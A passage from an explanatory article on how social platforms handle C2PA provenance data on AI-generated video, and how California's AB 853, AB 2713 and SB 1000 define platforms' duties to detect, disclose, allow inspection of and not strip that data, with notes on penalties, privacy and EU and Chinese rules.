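Comparisons over time also have to match the file type. LinkedIn and Pinterest missed the Post's OpenAI clip in October 2025 but labeled every OpenAI item in Indicator's March audit. This is better evidence of change than the rise in their overall scores, because both results are for OpenAI content. It still doesn't show whether the platforms or OpenAI improved, since OpenAI could have changed its manifests between the tests.

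YouTube's record shows that even a matched comparison can be unreliable. It put a notice on the Post's OpenAI clip in October, labeled all of Indicator's OpenAI items in March, and then missed the September researchers' OpenAI video. YouTube's labeling may have got worse, or the developer playground may write its files differently from the tools Indicator used. Posting files from both OpenAI products on the same day, from the same device, would help show which explanation is right.

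## What California requires of platforms from January 2027

On October 13, 2025, about a week before the Post published its results, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 853, which will forbid much of the platform conduct the newspaper found. The bill added duties for large online platforms to the California AI Transparency Act, a 2024 law that mainly covered companies that make AI generators. The platform duties start on January 1, 2027.

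Two bills that became law on September 30, 2026, changed the rules that Newsom signed in 2025. AB 2713 rewrote the section containing the platform duties but kept the start date, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). SB 1000, which took effect immediately, left that section alone but changed the definitions it relies on, including that of "provenance data".

### Who has to comply, and what a violation costs

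The law applies to social media platforms, file-sharing platforms, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines that are open to the public and had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months. The text of SB 1000, published by the news organization CalMatters, doesn't specify whether those users must be in California, but all eight platforms in the Post's test are far above the threshold.

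The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of violation counts separately. Only the state attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for it, so a viewer fooled by an unlabeled clip can't. If courts count only days, a platform that broke the rules for all of 2027 would owe 365 × $5,000, or about $1.8 million, which is very little for Google or Meta. If they also count each file, a platform that stripped 1,000 videos in one day would owe $5 million for that day. The law's text is unclear about which count is right.

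### The four duties

A platform must detect provenance data, tell users about it, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it.

The **detection** requirement covers any provenance data that is embedded in a file, attached to it or "otherwise associated with" it. AB 853 had covered only data embedded in or attached to the content. With Durable Content Credentials, a watermark leads to a copy of the manifest stored online, so the wider wording might require a platform to look for that copy even when the file arrives with no manifest.

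SB 1000 limits provenance data to formats that comply or work with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Content Credentials qualify. There is a good case that the IPTC's Digital Source Type tag does too, since it comes from a long-standing standards body, although it records how an item was made and not its full editing history. If the tag counts, a platform that reads only Content Credentials, as LinkedIn seemed to do in March 2026, would meet only part of the requirement. The platform duties probably don't cover a proprietary watermark with no link to a standard manifest.

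To give **notice**, a platform must provide an interface that "reliably indicates" whether provenance data identifies an item as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a device such as a camera. The platform must also make three facts "clearly and conspicuously" available: whether provenance data is present, whether there is a digital signature, and the name of the AI system or device.

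AB 2713 narrowed this duty. The original wording, in *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, required the interface to indicate reliably that the content was made by AI or captured by a device. Now the interface has to indicate what the provenance data identifies. A platform therefore doesn't have to work out whether an unmarked video is fake, and it doesn't break this rule by repeating a false statement in a valid manifest.

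**Inspection** can take any of three forms. The platform can display the data, link to a site that displays it, or let users download it. Under AB 853, the third option was to let users download the content with its data attached. Copyright owners privately objected that this would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators. The bill first made such downloads subject to federal copyright law. The committee then limited the download to the data alone, in a format that people can't easily attach to something else.

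According to CalMatters, the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America supported the resulting bill. Nobody registered opposition, and the final votes were 40–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly.

**The ban on stripping** at first applied only to content uploaded to a platform or distributed on it. AB 2713 extended it to content downloaded from the platform. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had argued that labels fail "at the point of greatest exposure", when content leaves a controlled environment and starts to circulate. The extension is the bill's most important change for someone who saves a clip from one platform and posts it on another.

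The ban covers digital signatures and "system provenance data", which is information about the tool used or the content's authenticity that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user. The credentials on the Post's clip clearly qualify, because they named Sora and OpenAI, not the journalist who made the clip.

### Scoring the Post's results

None of this applied in October 2025. But if the platforms treated the same clip in the same way in January 2027, the results would look like this:

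| Duty | YouTube | The other seven platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the data | Unknown; the credentials may have triggered its notice | Unknown |
| Give conspicuous notice | Probably failed | Failed |
| Let users inspect the data | Failed | Failed |
| Don't knowingly strip the data | Removed it; liability open to dispute | Removed it; liability open to dispute |

Detection happens inside the company, so outsiders can check it only if something appears on the screen. Unlike a newspaper, a prosecutor could demand the company's internal records.

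YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice seems unlikely to meet the law's requirements, because it was behind a click and didn't name Sora or mention that the file had a signature. A small icon in plain view that opens a panel with all the details might be enough, because the law requires the information to be conspicuously *available*.

Inspection is the clearest failure. The Post found that no platform let users access the data in any way, including the three methods the law permits. This is probably also the easiest failure to fix, because a platform could save the manifest when a user uploads a file and display its contents on request, without changing how it encodes video.

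### What "knowingly" and "technically feasible" leave open

Whether a platform has broken the ban on stripping is much harder to judge. Neither bill defines "knowingly", "technically feasible" or "strip".

A platform would have a poor defense if it claimed that its encoder dropped the manifest as a side effect and that nobody decided to remove it. The claim could have been a decent defense in 2023, but The Washington Post has since reported the result, and four of the eight platforms it tested belonged to companies on C2PA's steering committee at the time. The detection duty weakens the defense further. A platform that detects the data and then sends the file to an encoder known to discard it knows the data will be lost, and a platform that never looks for the data has broken the detection duty.

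A narrower version of the defense is that the company must know about the particular file. If the platform's phone app drops the manifest before sending a video, the company's own software has removed the data. A court would still have to decide whether the company knowingly stripped it from content "uploaded to" the platform.

C2PA's standard already provides for signing a re-encoded video, and the new manifests on TikTok's downloads in September 2026 suggest that signing at a very large scale is technically feasible. A platform could still argue that signing every size of every video is too expensive, but the ban's wording does not favor that argument. The ban on stripping mentions only technical feasibility, whereas the 2024 law required generators to include certain details where "technically feasible and reasonable".

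The most important dispute may be over the meaning of "strip." A platform might remove the manifest from a video but display all the manifest's contents beside the post. The company could say that the data is still "associated with" the content, a phrase the law uses for detection and inspection. A prosecutor would reply that the ban mentions stripping data *from* content, and that viewers now have to trust the platform's copy. The platform's argument is weaker when a user downloads the video, because the saved file is no longer connected to the page.

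TikTok's practice in September raises a similar problem. If TikTok replaces OpenAI's manifest with its own, the file still has Content Credentials but loses OpenAI's signature. The ban covers removing "any" system provenance data or digital signature, so adding a new manifest doesn't obviously excuse removing OpenAI's.

### What the platforms changed in 2026

Most of the platforms' announced changes in 2026 concern labels, including YouTube's detection system and the automatic labels that X began testing in November. Instagram's December rules limit the reach of realistic AI content that creators leave unlabeled. This puts pressure on uploaders to label their content but does not preserve the data in the file.

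These changes could help viewers without bringing a platform much closer to compliance. California requires a platform to show the tool named in a manifest, but not to guess whether an unmarked video is AI-generated. A "Made with AI" label from a detection system would leave out the tool, the signature and any way to inspect them.

TikTok's July announcement was more relevant to Content Credentials, because TikTok's new seat on C2PA's steering committee gives it influence over the standard. According to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), TikTok also announced an in-app guide to spotting AI content and tests of new tools against AI-run spam accounts. It did not promise to preserve credentials on uploads from elsewhere.

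*TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok announced more transparency measures at its Safety and Innovation Summit in November, including a public tool for checking whether content is AI-made. The tool covers only content from TikTok's and its parent ByteDance's own apps, according to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026), so it wouldn't help a viewer who found the Post's Sora clip on TikTok. It looks closer to what California requires of ByteDance as a maker of AI generators, since every such company must offer a free way to check for its own output.

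None of the other announcements includes a commitment to preserve Content Credentials either. Platforms may be waiting until the deadline to make changes, so a test in January 2027 could produce quite different results.

### The makers' side of the law

Platforms can preserve only what generators put into files. SB 1000 addresses gaps like the one in the developer version of Sora more directly than the platform rules do, because it requires every publicly accessible generator in California to put hidden provenance information in its images, video and audio where technically feasible. The earlier law applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users.

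The hidden information must follow recognized industry standards. Before SB 1000, a generator could comply by using a signal that platforms had no duty to read, and viewers would never know it was there. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, gave this as one of his reasons for the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

SB 1000 also requires the information to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Anyone can delete an ordinary manifest, so a generator will probably need a watermark as well, ideally one that links to a stored manifest. That would make the platforms' wider detection duty much more important than its wording suggests.

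### What people may conclude from a missing label

Becker also worried that visible labels make people assume unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect. SB 1000 therefore dropped the requirement that generators offer users a visible label. But AB 2713, which became law the same day, still requires platforms to display conspicuous notices.

The two bills are less contradictory than they seem. A platform's notice must also identify content captured by a camera, so viewers should eventually see three groups of posts: those marked as AI, those marked as camera footage, and those with no usable data. This is more informative than dividing posts into labeled and unlabeled.

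The platform requirements start in January 2027, but camera and phone makers don't have to include provenance data by default until 2028, and then only in devices first produced for sale from that year. Throughout 2027, most real footage will probably have no credentials. A fake will have none either if somebody deleted them, so a viewer who treats a missing notice as a sign of authenticity will mistake that fake for real footage.

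Becker's concern is about what people believe when they see unlabeled clips, and the research that the Post cited in favor of labels doesn't address that.

### The privacy objection

A platform that preserves provenance data also preserves whatever the data reveals about people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to investigative reporters anonymously. Although she has used no AI, the file's provenance data might identify her.

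WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules, so its objection is to how companies and lawmakers carry them out.

Under California's law, a platform may remove the filmmaker's name because it is not system provenance data. AB 2713 adds that the duties to detect, notify and allow inspection don't require a platform to keep, display or offer for download any personal information. Under SB 1000, the generators' checking tools generally can't reveal personal information unless the person has expressly agreed, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains.

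AB 2713 has a drafting gap, though, because its exception for personal information refers only to the first three duties and not to the ban on stripping. That ban protects digital signatures, which the law defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the data. The signer is usually a company, such as OpenAI for the Post's clip, so the gap does no harm. But if a photographer signs a file in her own name, a platform that removes the signature to protect her privacy may be breaking the law. A court could well read the exception as covering the ban too.

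Removing only a name from a manifest is also difficult, because an edited manifest fails validation. C2PA's specification allows software to redact some statements from an earlier manifest and record the redaction in a new one. A platform that hasn't built this feature would have to either keep the name or remove the whole manifest, and privacy would give it a defensible reason to continue removing manifests.

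These protections apply too late for the filmmaker if she sends the file straight to a newsroom. Her best protection is to delete the file's manifest before sending it, but she has to know that the data is there. The ban doesn't prevent her from deleting it, because it applies to large platforms, not their users.

### The EU and China

The European Union's main rule on marking AI content, Article 50 of its AI Act, mostly binds the companies that make AI systems and the people and organizations that deploy them. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that it took effect on the same August 2026 weekend as California's rules for generators, and that Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on the subject. Article 50 itself does not forbid platforms from stripping the embedded data from videos that others made and posted. China's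 labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require platforms to label AI-generated content that users post.
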